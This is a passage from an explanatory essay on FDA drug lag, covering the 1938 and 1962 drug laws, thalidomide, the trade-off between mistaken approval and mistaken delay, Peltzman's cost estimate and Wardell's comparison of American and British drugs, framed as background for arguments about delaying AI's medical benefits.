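# Drug lag, the "invisible graveyard" and the cost of delaying AI's medical benefits

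## The 1962 drug law and two ways a regulator can err

Drug lag is how much later a useful medicine reaches patients than it would have under looser rules, or than it reached patients in another country. Since the 1970s, some economists and pharmacologists have argued that this lag kills large numbers of Americans, and that almost nobody counts these deaths because the patients die of the illness they already had. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. They argue that if AI is going to speed up medicine, each month that governments or companies hold it back leads to the deaths of patients whom the missing treatments would have saved.

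That depends partly on AI and partly on how good the original argument was. For drugs, there are about sixty years of evidence, much of it about a 1962 law. In that law, Congress changed the rules for how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which medicines may go on sale, judges new drugs. Critics of the agency say most of the trouble began with that change.

### The rules from 1938

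The older rules came from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which Congress passed the year after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibacterial drug, killed 107 people. In *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok, who run FDAReview.org and are among the FDA's sharpest critics, rank that episode as the worst drug disaster of the decades before 1962.

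In the 1938 act, the U.S. Congress (1938) forbade anyone to ship a new drug across state lines until an application for it had taken effect. The applicant had to file full reports of the drug's safety tests, along with its ingredients, method of manufacture and proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the date, to no later than 180 days after filing. They could refuse it if the tests were inadequate or did not show the drug to be safe, or if they had too little information to tell. The manufacturer therefore already had to prove that a drug was safe, but officials approved it by default if they did not act within sixty days.

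Efficacy, meaning whether the drug does what its maker claims, was not among the grounds for refusal. In practice, though, the FDA had to weigh the benefits of lifesaving drugs, as the political scientist David Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). The agency's commissioner told Congress in 1964 that a dictionary definition of "safe" would have driven insulin off the market. The agency still could not demand evidence of those benefits. The act also exempted drugs that a company supplied to "qualified" investigators for testing from the whole procedure, and in effect nobody supervised the tests, including those on people.

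### Thalidomide

Thalidomide, a German sedative, went on sale in Europe in about 1957. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She recalled in an interview for the FDA's history office that her supervisors chose her because a sleeping pill looked like an easy case for a beginner.

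She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps in the application. The clinical section relied on reports from about thirty doctors, most of which seemed to her like testimonials. As each sixty-day limit approached, the FDA told Merrell in writing that the application was incomplete, and Merrell sent more material. Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed a painful tingling in the hands and feet after some months on the drug. She reasoned that if the drug could damage an adult's nerves in that time, it might harm a fetus exposed for longer. Merrell had no data on use throughout pregnancy, but offered to put a warning on the label.

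In April 1961 Merrell also began to stress that thalidomide was much safer than barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills of the day, which people often used to kill themselves. The company kept repeating that nobody could commit suicide with thalidomide. This is the basic argument against delay, that people were dying from the inferior product while the FDA waited. Kelsey granted that it had "a grain of truth" but thought it did not outweigh what nobody yet knew about the drug.

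On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey admitted to being very surprised. She had objected that nobody had shown the drug to be safe, but had not predicted birth defects. Doctors attributed birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide to thalidomide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

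Thalidomide did some harm in the United States too. By Seidman's figures, Merrell had distributed over 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 physicians under the testing exemption. About 20,000 patients received them, including 624 whom doctors reported as pregnant. Women who had taken the tablets in the first three months of pregnancy had ten babies with deformities. The company had told some of the physicians that approval was close and that they need not worry much about records. The FDA did not learn how many physicians had received the tablets until April 1962, after Merrell had withdrawn its application.

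Kelsey counted at least seven more cases in which the mother had got the drug abroad. An American survivors' group, in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, divides the official total of seventeen slightly differently, into nine and eight, and considers it an undercount. It probably is, since Kelsey did not claim to have found every case and pointed out that nobody knew how many miscarriages the drug had caused.

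### What Congress changed in 1962

The FDA's short biography *Frances Oldham Kelsey* notes that a bill to tighten the drug laws was already pending. Its supporters had been fighting for it for five or six years. Kelsey recalled that once the newspapers had the thalidomide story, the opposition disappeared and the bill passed unanimously. The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, often called the Kefauver-Harris amendments after their sponsors, made three changes that matter here.

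The best known is the efficacy requirement. A manufacturer now had to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug would have the effect claimed on the label. Congress defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials on patients, by qualified experts. In a controlled trial, researchers compare people who take the drug with similar people who do not, to distinguish the drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway.

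Congress also ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not act on its application. The law now required full premarket approval, meaning that the FDA had to judge the evidence and approve a drug before it could be sold. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the applicant a hearing, and the applicant could agree to a longer period, but a missed deadline no longer allowed the drug to go on sale.

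Finally, the amendments put human testing under FDA supervision. The agency could now require a company to report its animal tests before giving a drug to people, and to keep records of what happened in the trials. Investigators had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they judged this infeasible or against the patient's interests.

The thalidomide affair is weak support for the efficacy requirement. The FDA had kept the drug off the market on safety grounds under the 1938 law, and a proof of efficacy might not have stopped it, since thalidomide worked as a sedative. The American victims were harmed through the testing exemption, which the 1962 law's rules on supervision and consent addressed directly. One could therefore think that part of the law was a sound response to thalidomide and that another part was a harmful addition that passed because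 of the scandal. Klein and Tabarrok come close to this position, since they want Congress to drop the efficacy requirement altogether.

Seidman fairly sets out a separate case for requiring proof of efficacy. Doctors choose prescription drugs for their patients but do not bear the consequences of a bad choice. They cannot learn much from a few dozen patients without a controlled experiment, and they cannot read the whole literature, so they rely on what the manufacturer provides. A useless drug can also do real damage, because a patient may take it instead of one that works.

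Better evidence required more paperwork, money and time. Seidman repeats figures from an official of the drug company Parke-Davis. In 1938 the firm submitted 27 pages to get a preparation of epinephrine onto the market. A new drug in 1958 took 430 pages, a contraceptive in 1962 took 12,370, and the anesthetic ketamine in 1968 took about 72,000, in 167 volumes. These are different kinds of drug, and page counts were already rising steeply by the year the amendments passed, so the law cannot account for all of the increase.

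### Mistaken approval and mistaken delay

Anyone who decides whether a drug may go on sale can go wrong in two ways. Klein and Tabarrok arrange them in a grid in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*. With useless drugs added to the harmful ones, it looks like this:

| | The drug is good | The drug is harmful or useless |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator allows it** | Correct decision | Mistaken approval (Type I error) |
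| **The regulator refuses it or holds it back** | Mistaken delay (Type II error) | Correct decision |

For a given amount of evidence, a regulator can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each drug gets a score from its trial. Useless drugs score 0 on average and good drugs score 2, but chance spreads the scores around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the regulator approves every drug that scores above 1, it approves about 16% of useless drugs and rejects about 16% of good ones. If it raises the threshold to 2, it approves only about 2% of useless drugs but rejects half of the good ones.

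A bigger trial reduces both kinds of error but takes longer. With four times as many patients, the scatter halves, and with the bar back at 1, both error rates drop to about 2%. But recruiting and following those patients takes time, and meanwhile every good drug in the queue is unavailable, including those that will pass easily. "Mistaken delay" therefore has to cover slowness as well as refusal, and slowness is the form of the error that carries over most naturally to AI.

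How strict drug approval should be depends on the harm from approving a bad drug and the harm from delaying or rejecting a good one. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia, but that as a mere sedative it was not worth a single deformed child. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that its members were "choosing one set of deaths and suffering and illness and cost against another". Klein and Tabarrok conclude that faster approval could cause hundreds of additional deaths and still be right if it saved thousands of lives.

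An agency has to trade safety for speed only if it already uses its time well. If applications sit idle, it can speed up without reducing safety. Klein and Tabarrok believe that something like this happened in the 1990s, after drug companies began paying fees toward the cost of review. Approvals came faster, and the share of drugs later withdrawn did not rise.

They also hold that mistaken approval is the less dangerous error because it corrects itself. A bad drug leads to sick people, complaints and lawsuits, whereas nothing comparable draws attention to a good drug that never arrives. This argument has some merit, but thalidomide shows how slow the correction can be. The drug was on sale in Germany for at least four years before its maker withdrew it. It caused birth defects at doses that had no noticeable effect on the mother, and as late as 1961 Merrell was citing its wide use as proof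 that any problem would already have come to light.

### Drug lag, drug loss and the invisible graveyard

Stricter testing can deprive patients of a drug by delaying it or by preventing anyone from developing it. The delay is called drug lag, and researchers can measure it at least roughly by comparing when the same drug went on sale in different countries.

Drug loss refers to useful drugs that are never developed because the rules make them too expensive. It is much harder to measure than drug lag because there is no approval date to look up and often no molecule to identify. It probably affects rare diseases most, because testing a drug doesn't get cheaper when fewer people will buy it. A company may therefore never earn back the cost of testing a treatment for a few thousand patients.

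The people who die in the meantime are in what Tabarrok calls the "invisible graveyard". He used the phrase in an August 2015 post on the blog Marginal Revolution to describe patients whom a rejected but useful drug would have saved. The passage is mainly about incentives. He argued that officials fear approving a bad drug more than rejecting a good one, because the bad drug's victims have names and appear in the newspapers. He returned to the phrase during the Covid-19 pandemic in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), after the FDA's slowness over home tests convinced him that ordinary people could finally see the graveyard too.

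Will Rinehart (2024) quoted the 2015 passage in *Extending Years of Life Through Innovations in Drug Therapy*, an essay on the deaths of his parents. His mother lived for six years after being diagnosed with lung cancer, thanks largely to a type of drug that first reached the market in the early 2000s. A patient with the same disease a generation earlier would have had no such drug, and nobody would have attributed that death to its absence. Rinehart hoped AI would keep pushing death rates down. He did not say that slowing AI would lead to more deaths, but that is easy to infer from what he wrote.

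The number of deaths caused by drug lag depends on what patients do while they wait. A long lag may kill very few people if an existing drug is nearly as good as the delayed one, but the toll is higher than a count of untreated patients would suggest if the substitute is dangerous. Tabarrok's *Peltzman Revisited* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) reports the economist Casey Mulligan's argument for the second possibility, which is that people without a vaccine fall back on measures such as closing schools and canceling medical appointments, and nobody has to prove those safe or effective. Any death toll is therefore an estimate of what would have happened under different rules. In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the first serious attempt to weigh the costs of the 1962 amendments against their benefits, and concluded that the amendments had left patients worse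 off.

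## Peltzman's 1973 estimate of what the law cost patients

Peltzman circulated a first version of his study in 1972, then published it in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973 and as a book in 1974. The economist Milton Friedman brought the study to a wide audience in January 1973, when he described its findings in *Newsweek* and suggested that perhaps the country should abolish the FDA. The figures differ slightly between versions, and people who quote them do not always say which version they used.

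Peltzman wanted to know whether the 1962 amendments had left people who buy medicines better off. The amendments helped them if the efficacy requirement stopped them from paying for drugs that did not work, and hurt them if the cost of meeting the requirement also kept effective drugs off the market. To put a dollar value on each effect, he had to estimate how many drugs the law had kept off the market, how many of those would have been useless, and what the rest would have been worth.

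### How many new drugs went missing

Peltzman mainly counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active substance nobody had marketed before. This is the usual measure of drug innovation, since it leaves out new brand names and new mixtures of old ingredients. He tabulated those other products separately. His yearly averages were:

| Period | New chemical entities | Other new drugs |
|---|---|---|
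| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

An average of 42 new chemical entities were introduced each year in 1951–62, compared with 16 a year in 1963–70. The timing suggests that the law contributed to the fall, but the number might have fallen anyway, so Peltzman needed to estimate how many would have been introduced without the law.

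Peltzman assumed that drug companies develop more new drugs when they expect to sell more. In his equation, the number of new chemical entities each year depended on how many had already appeared and on recent averages of two measures of demand, prescriptions filled outside hospitals and consumer spending on doctors' services. He fitted the equation to the years 1948–62, where it explained about 80% of the variation, and then used later demand to predict how many new entities would have appeared without the law. Demand had held up well, and Mulligan's 2021 paper on the study gives the prediction as about 41 a year, close to the 1950s rate. Peltzman attributed the entire gap between 41 and 16 to the amendments.

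The drugs that were approved also took longer to develop. *Trends*, a summary of the 1972 version in the libertarian magazine Reason, mentions evidence that the law had added at least two years to a drug's development time.

### Whether doctors had been buying useless drugs

Fewer new drugs could be good news if the missing ones were useless drugs that doctors would have prescribed because of the manufacturers' claims.

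Peltzman reasoned that sales of a useless drug would start high, while doctors still believed the maker, and then fall as they saw that their patients were not getting better. He used the prices and market shares of new and old drugs within each therapeutic category (drugs for the same kind of illness) to estimate the demand for new drugs shortly after launch and again four years later. According to Seidman, the two demand curves for the years before 1962 were nearly the same. Peltzman concluded that doctors had judged new drugs about right from the start and that the law had little waste to prevent.

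The same comparison for drugs launched after 1962 gave a similar result. As Mulligan notes, these drugs held their sales no better as a group than the unscreened drugs of the 1950s. This is awkward for the law's defenders, because the later drugs had all passed the FDA's efficacy review and should have done better.

Peltzman also checked the sales data against expert opinion, using ratings from hospitals, from panels that advised state public-assistance agencies, and from the American Medical Association (AMA). In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, the Duke University economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas review this evidence and write that the ratings suggest fewer than 10% of new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after the law. The AMA's ratings are a little more favorable to the law, since the drugs it considered ineffective were more common before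 1963. But those drugs made up a slightly larger share of drug sales after the law. They also lost market share after launch, which is some evidence that doctors learn from experience, as Peltzman's test requires.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Peltzman valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid for a product and what they did pay. Suppose a new drug costs $3 a course, five patients might take it, and the maker's claims exaggerate its value to each of them by up to $2.

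| Patient | Would pay if the claims were true | What the drug is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $8 |
| B | $8 | $6 |
| C | $6 | $4 |
| D | $4 | $2 |
| E | $2 | $0 |

At launch, A, B, C and D buy the drug. D pays $3 for something worth $2, wasting $1. When patients learn the drug's true value, D stops buying, and sales drop from four courses to three. Peltzman looked for this kind of drop and did not find it. A, B and C keep buying, because the drug is worth $18 to them together and costs them $9. A rule that kept this drug off the market would save D $1 but cost the other three their $9 surplus.

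If the drug did nothing, the four buyers would each have wasted $3, and the same rule would save them $12 at no cost to anyone. The answer therefore depends heavily on how many of the missing drugs were worthless, and Peltzman thought he had shown that few were.

Peltzman made this calculation for new drugs as a group. He had decided that demand at launch before 1962 was close to the true demand, so he compared it with demand at launch after 1962. The later curve was lower, and he counted the drop as a loss to patients. Some of the drop came from drugs that never appeared, and some from the law's limits on manufacturers' claims, which left doctors with less information about the drugs that did appear.

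Seidman gives the totals. Consumers saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. They lost roughly $300–400 million a year from the reduced flow of drugs and information, and another $50 million because existing drugs faced fewer new competitors and so cost more. (Peltzman had estimated that the price of existing drugs went up by 0.13% for each 1% of the market that new drugs lost.)

The net loss is therefore about $250–350 million a year. Peltzman gave the same figure in his 1974 summary, where he put it at about 6% of drug sales. In the 1973 article, he compared the effect to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. Reason gives a wider range of $250–500 million for the 1972 version.

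Some popular accounts misstate the $300–400 million figure. Reason's *Spotlight*, a later profile of Peltzman, calls it a "net cost" and describes it as sickness and death the withheld drugs could have prevented. It is a gross figure, the largest of the losses before subtracting the savings on ineffective drugs or adding the $50 million loss from weaker competition.

Peltzman's estimate is also a sum of money, and nobody can convert it into a number of deaths. A slightly better heartburn remedy that millions of people would pay a little extra for could add as much consumer surplus as a drug that saves a few hundred lives. His total does not distinguish between the two, and he did not estimate how many of the missing drugs would have treated fatal diseases.

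### Another thalidomide against another streptomycin

The $250–350 million leaves out rare but very large effects, such as a drug disaster that stricter testing prevents or a major advance that it delays. Peltzman considered these separately and much more tentatively. In Reason's account, he valued preventing a disaster like thalidomide at about $100 million and put the cost of delaying an innovation like streptomycin, an antibiotic used against tuberculosis, at around $1 billion. He argued that two extra years of testing were at least as likely to cause such a delay as to prevent such a disaster. To break even on those figures, testing would have to prevent ten such disasters for every such delay.

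All of these inputs are uncertain. As Seidman points out, nobody knew how many disasters there would be with or without the amendments, which major advances were likely, how long the law would delay them, or what dollar value to put on death and disease. An FDA witness told the Senate that he did not know what value to put on a child born without arms or legs. Comparing deaths and injuries directly would avoid that problem, but it would still require guesses about disasters and discoveries that had not happened.

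Peltzman seems to have recognized how speculative this was. By Seidman's account, he thought it safest to conclude that the amendments had so far brought no significant gains in safety and had not prevented or delayed any extraordinary advance in treatment. He still believed that the procedures were too cautious, and that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster progress. But this was a judgment about the long-run effects of such a system. People who cite the 1973 study as proof that the 1962 law had already killed large numbers of patients attribute to Peltzman a claim he avoided making.

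### Whether the law caused the decline

The FDA correctly replied that the decline had begun before 1962. By the agency's count, which leaves out salts and esters of older drugs, it approved 56 new chemical entities in 1959, 47 in 1960, 36 in 1961, 26 in 1962 and 12 in 1963. Peltzman's four-year averages hide the earlier part of this decline because they combine the peak year of 1959 with the much weaker years that followed.

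Peltzman knew about the earlier fall in new drugs, but he argued that the important thing was how their number related to the demand for medicine, not the raw count. In his equation, that relationship changed when the amendments came in. Seidman notes that the FDA never responded to this argument.

It is a reasonable defense against the charge of having overlooked the earlier decline, but it doesn't establish that the law caused the later one. The equation takes account of demand and almost nothing else. Anything besides the law that made drugs harder to develop after 1962 would also have widened the gap between prediction and reality, and Peltzman assigned the whole gap to the law. Grabowski and colleagues list several candidates:

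- The discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easier opportunities, leaving diseases that scientists did not understand well enough to treat. The FDA came to favor this explanation.
- Thalidomide may have frightened doctors and drug companies. Lebergott, the economist who told senators that they were choosing between two sets of deaths, argued that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".
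- Safety science had improved. Companies might have adopted the new and more expensive tests anyway, to protect themselves from lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

Lebergott's point also weakens Peltzman's valuation. If thalidomide made doctors warier of new drugs, demand for them at launch would have dropped after 1962 whatever Congress did, and Peltzman would have counted the drop as harm from the law.

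In 1972 another economist, Martin Baily, had tried to separate the effect of the law from that of dwindling research opportunities. He related new drugs to past research spending, with one variable for the amendments and another for recent discoveries, and found that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues extended the data from 1969 to 1974, recent discoveries no longer had a statistically significant effect. The effect of the law remained, but Baily's variable for the law only distinguished the years before the amendments from the years after, so it would also pick up anything else that changed at about the same time.

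A better approach is to compare the United States with a country where scientists faced the same difficulties under looser rules. The Duke economists Grabowski and Vernon used Britain, where drug companies also dealt with thalidomide and had fewer easy discoveries left to make. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, they report that research spending per new drug rose in both countries but rose more in the United States, and that tighter regulation by itself had roughly doubled the American cost. This supports Peltzman's claim that the law had a large effect, but not his claim that it explains the whole decline.

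### Whether sales show what a drug is worth

The FDA also argued that the missing drugs did not matter much. Its officials said the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so the decline must have been among drugs that added little. Peltzman replied that the agency's criteria for "important" were highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a statistically significant change.

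He was right that the criteria were unstable. Four FDA lists from 1971 to 1974 put the number of important drugs introduced in 1959 at 21, 8, 9 and 4. But the lists agree fairly well on the trend. The average number of important drugs introduced per year fell by 21% to 32% between 1951–62 and 1963–70, depending on the list. This contradicts the FDA's claim that the number held steady, but the fall was much smaller than the roughly 60% drop in all new chemical entities. If the lists are roughly right, the drugs lost were on average less valuable than the ones that still reached the market.

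Sales data, however, suggest that the drugs lost were not mostly trivial. Grabowski and colleagues found that the 233 new chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 had captured 20% of drug sales by the end of that period, while the 76 introduced in 1967–71 had captured 5.5%. The market share of new drugs fell about as fast as their number. If mostly trivial drugs had disappeared, the average share per new drug should have risen, but it did not.

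This only helps if sales reflect medical value, and Senator Gaylord Nelson disputed that when he questioned Peltzman at hearings in 1973. He and his staff insisted that experts should judge a drug's worth. Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, though most experts said they should hardly have used it at all. Peltzman denied that demand determines a drug's scientific value, but said that if a drug was truly a significant advance, "somebody ought to be buying it".

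That seems right for major advances, which doctors hear about quickly. It is less convincing for useless drugs, since doctors learn little from their own patients without a controlled trial. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a later reply to Peltzman, treats drugs as "credence goods", products whose quality only a good trial can reveal. It argues that without a referee, companies that run cheap, poor trials would drive out those that run expensive, good ones. If doctors often cannot tell that a drug is useless even after years of prescribing it, then steady sales over four years do not show that the drug works. The expert ratings matter to Peltzman's case because they do not depend on doctors learning from experience.

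Peltzman's estimate depends heavily on his belief that demand before 1962 was well informed, so that the lower demand afterward counted as a loss. If the claims of the 1950s had misled doctors and they had never found out, some of that drop would be a benefit of the law.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made a more technical criticism of the learning test. They argued that total demand does not show what individual doctors have learned, because doctors respond to uncertainty in different ways. Some believe the advertising and prescribe too much at first, while others hold back and prescribe too little. Suppose twenty doctors try a useless drug and drop it within four years, while twenty others wait to see how a good drug performs and then adopt it. Total sales of new drugs stay the same. Peltzman would find no waste, even though the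 first twenty doctors' patients had paid for a useless drug, perhaps for years.

Peltzman accepted the point in principle but argued that it did not bias his central finding that the costs far exceeded the benefits. His position has some support, because demand for new drugs at launch fell after 1962. If many doctors had been holding back because they could not tell good drugs from bad, FDA approval should have reassured them and demand should have risen. But the thalidomide scare could also explain the fall, so the evidence does not settle the matter.

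The demand curve also gives a distorted measure of what a drug is worth to the patient, because the doctors who choose the drugs probably care less about price than patients would, and patients often do not pay the full price. This makes the dollar amounts less reliable, but it probably distorts the gains and losses in similar ways, so it need not change which is larger.

### How much of the estimate survives

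The disagreement over valuation matters less because Peltzman's estimated losses, $350–450 million a year, far exceed his estimated savings of about $100 million. With his other figures unchanged, the law would have broken even only if either Americans had been wasting about four times as much on useless drugs as he estimated, or the law had caused only about a quarter of the decline.

The Duke economists' work suggests that the law caused more of the drop than that. If the law doubled the cost of developing a new drug, the same research spending would have produced about 32 new chemical entities a year without it, instead of 16. The earlier average was 42, so the law would account for 16 of the 26 missing drugs, or about 60%. As a rough adjustment, scaling Peltzman's losses down to 60% and leaving the savings unchanged gives a net loss of roughly $110–170 million a year, or 2–3% of drug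 sales. The loss could be larger, because companies might have spent more on research under looser rules, and because Grabowski and colleagues deliberately set up their comparison so that any errors would understate the effect of regulation. It would be smaller if the missing drugs were less important than average.

James Jondrow reached the opposite conclusion in a 1972 doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin by leaving out the missing drugs. He estimated a similar amount of ineffective drug use before the law, but the only costs he counted were the higher research costs that companies passed on to consumers. He found that the benefits were more than twice the costs. Assigning no value to the missing drugs is hard to defend when even the FDA's lists show fewer important ones.

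An economist on the staff of a federal review panel concluded that the evidence did not allow firm judgments about the amendments' overall effect on consumers, and Seidman thought this was perhaps correct. It seems correct about the size of the effect, but Peltzman probably had the stronger argument about its direction, at least for the effects he could measure in money.

Peltzman's policy conclusion was less well supported than his estimate. He wrote that consumers would be better off returning to the situation before 1962, but he had compared two periods that differed in everything that made regulation stricter. The efficacy requirement, the supervision of human trials and the end of automatic approval all arrived together, at a time when thalidomide had made officials more cautious regardless of the law. His figures cannot show how much of the loss came from any one of these, and officials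 would still have had thalidomide as a reason for caution if the law had been repealed.

Peltzman's method also could not identify the drugs that patients were missing. Nelson demanded that he name just one significant drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman mentioned two British heart drugs but would not vouch for them, since he was an economist, not a pharmacologist.

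## The drug lag dispute: American and British medicines compared

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, was better placed than Peltzman to answer Senator Nelson's question, but had not yet published his results when Nelson asked it. Later that year, his *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) compared the medicines that doctors in the two countries could prescribe. Britain had similar standards of medical practice and an inventive drug industry, but looser rules. From 1963 a committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale. Companies did not have to cooperate, but almost all did. Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971.

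### Counting the drugs

Wardell listed 180 drugs that were new to one or both countries between 1962 and 1971, in nine areas of medicine. If both countries had a drug by the end of 1971, he called it "mutually available" and counted how long one had it before the other. If only one country had it, he called it "exclusively available" and counted the time since its launch. He then added up the "drug-years" by which each country was ahead. Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, a 1975 book that Wardell wrote with the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna, give these totals:

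| | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that both countries had by the end of 1971 | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
| Total lead on those drugs | 120 drug-years | 59 drug-years |
| Drugs that only one country had | 77 | 21 |
| Total time on sale for those drugs | 256 drug-years | 68 drug-years |

The remaining 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year.

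The lag was fairly small for the 82 drugs that both countries eventually got, with Britain's net lead averaging about nine months. The bigger difference was in the drugs that Americans still did not have. Britain was furthest ahead in drugs for the heart, lungs and digestive system and in diuretics, which make the body shed water. Neither country had a clear lead in cancer drugs.

A count like this treats a breakthrough the same as a near-copy of an old drug. It could also reflect business decisions, since companies may prefer to launch at home. But that preference can't explain the pattern for drugs discovered in American laboratories, which Grabowski and Vernon tracked separately. Of the 57 that went on sale in Britain in 1960–62, 38 were already on sale in the United States. Of the 28 that went on sale in Britain in 1972–74, only 8 were already on sale in the United States, while 18 either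 reached Americans later or had not yet reached them.

The lag in timing lasted well beyond Wardell's first study. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977–87, counts 114 drugs introduced first in Britain and 41 introduced first in the United States. But by then the countries were much closer in the number of exclusive drugs, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

### What the drugs were worth

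To find out whether the missing drugs mattered, Wardell surveyed specialists at British teaching hospitals about five conditions, asking what would happen to their patients without the newer drugs. For two newer asthma drugs, they expected only a third of patients to be unaffected and 19% to have a worse prognosis. They thought a fifth of the patients taking carbenoxolone, a stomach ulcer drug, were avoiding surgery because of it. They expected more than half of their kidney-infection patients to do just as well without co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial drug.

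These are the opinions of doctors who had chosen to prescribe the drugs, so they probably lean in the drugs' favor. Wardell warned that they were subjective. They are decent evidence that the drugs were useful, but poor evidence of how many lives the drugs saved.

He also gave doctors in Rochester, New York, a list of twelve drugs. The average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them. Only 6 of 45 relevant specialists had heard of salbutamol, the drug of its kind that British experts used most for asthma. Doctors who knew what a drug offered usually wanted it. The lack of complaints from American doctors was therefore weak evidence that their patients were missing nothing.

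Wardell and Lasagna also made an early attempt to estimate the deaths caused by the drug lag, using sleeping pills as their example. Nitrazepam, a benzodiazepine, was much safer in overdose than barbiturates, and Britain had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill five years before the United States did. They extrapolated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in those five years. Nitrazepam had taken over a third of the market in New Zealand, so they reasoned that a third of the American deaths, or roughly 1,200, were preventable.

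The estimate of 1,200 assumes that the people who switched would have been as likely to poison themselves as those who did not. It also attributes deaths to the lack of an approved sleeping pill when doctors could have prevented them with drugs they already had. Two other benzodiazepines, Valium and Librium, were sold in the United States for other purposes, and doctors could legally prescribe them for sleep, though the FDA's position discouraged this. Official support for a safer pill would probably have saved some lives, but the figure of 1,200 is a guess.

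### Whether British patients paid for it

Patients who get new drugs earlier are also exposed to their side effects earlier. Wardell looked for evidence that this had caused many deaths in Britain and found none. British researchers followed up 100 randomly chosen reports of drug reactions and attributed 14 deaths to drugs, mostly from familiar reactions to old drugs. A North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients found 27 deaths caused by drugs, only two of which involved new or recent drugs.

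The North American result is weak evidence about Britain, because the dispute was about new drugs that American patients did not get. Old drugs cause more deaths partly because more people take them. The British evidence suggests that new drugs did little total harm, the relevant measure for comparing the two countries' policies, but it does not show that a new drug was as safe for each patient as an old one.

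Wardell found three drugs, available in Britain but not in the United States, that later proved toxic enough to be withdrawn or restricted. One was ibufenac, an arthritis drug that could damage the liver. He judged the harm from all three to be small.

The hardest case for Wardell was a wave of asthma deaths in Britain in the 1960s, especially among young people. Researchers blamed the overuse of inhalers. Wardell did not count these deaths against Britain's approval policy because the rise began before the only new inhaled drug was selling in large amounts. But one proposed explanation was a high-strength version of an old drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. If that explanation is right, Americans were better off without the product, though nobody had asked the FDA to approve it.

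Wardell concluded that the United States had "lost more than it has gained" from its caution since thalidomide. He wanted the FDA to release drugs earlier and watch them more closely once they were on sale, but unlike Peltzman, he did not want to repeal the 1962 amendments. He and Lasagna suspected that the main problem was how officials interpreted the law.

### The FDA's defense and its retreat

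At Nelson's hearings in early 1973, FDA officials denied that there was a problem. They said important drugs kept arriving at a steady rate, but their own lists contradicted this. They added that any lag came from insisting on proper trials. Henry Simmons, head of the agency's Bureau of Drugs, said he knew of no significant foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" for which Americans lacked a good alternative.

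Seidman points out that this was close to circular. The FDA decided what counted as known, so a drug it had not approved would almost automatically fail the test. The claim about alternatives was also doubtful. The two British heart drugs Peltzman had mentioned were practolol and oxprenolol. A similar drug, propranolol, was sold in the United States, but it was unsafe for some patients with asthma or heart failure who could take one of the other two.

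The officials objected to putting a price on a life. They could still have compared deaths with deaths, but they saw no need to, because they denied that any valuable drug was missing. Although they had not measured the system's benefits or its risks, they told the senators that the benefits far outweighed the risks.

In September 1974, Richard Crout, the new head of the Bureau of Drugs, appeared alongside Wardell before Senator Edward Kennedy and took back part of this. He said that some of the drugs available only abroad offered "potential gains", meaning somewhat better effectiveness, safety or convenience. He called any lag in important drugs "an inevitable result" of the legal standards for safety and effectiveness, but he opposed repealing the amendments.

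This was a concession, but a much smaller one than admitting that the lag had killed large numbers of people. "Inevitable" also seems too strong. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who believed there were already enough heart drugs, had been able to block new ones. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Approvals resumed under the same law after it changed its management. Wardell told Kennedy that the agency had improved markedly, and by mid-1974 Britain's lead in antibacterial drugs had disappeared.

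Some of the delay was probably due to slow administration. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA took 34 months on average to review an application, though the legal limit was six. Wardell thought the agency could save at least two years by reviewing trial results as they came in, without requiring less evidence.

### Separating the law from a worldwide decline

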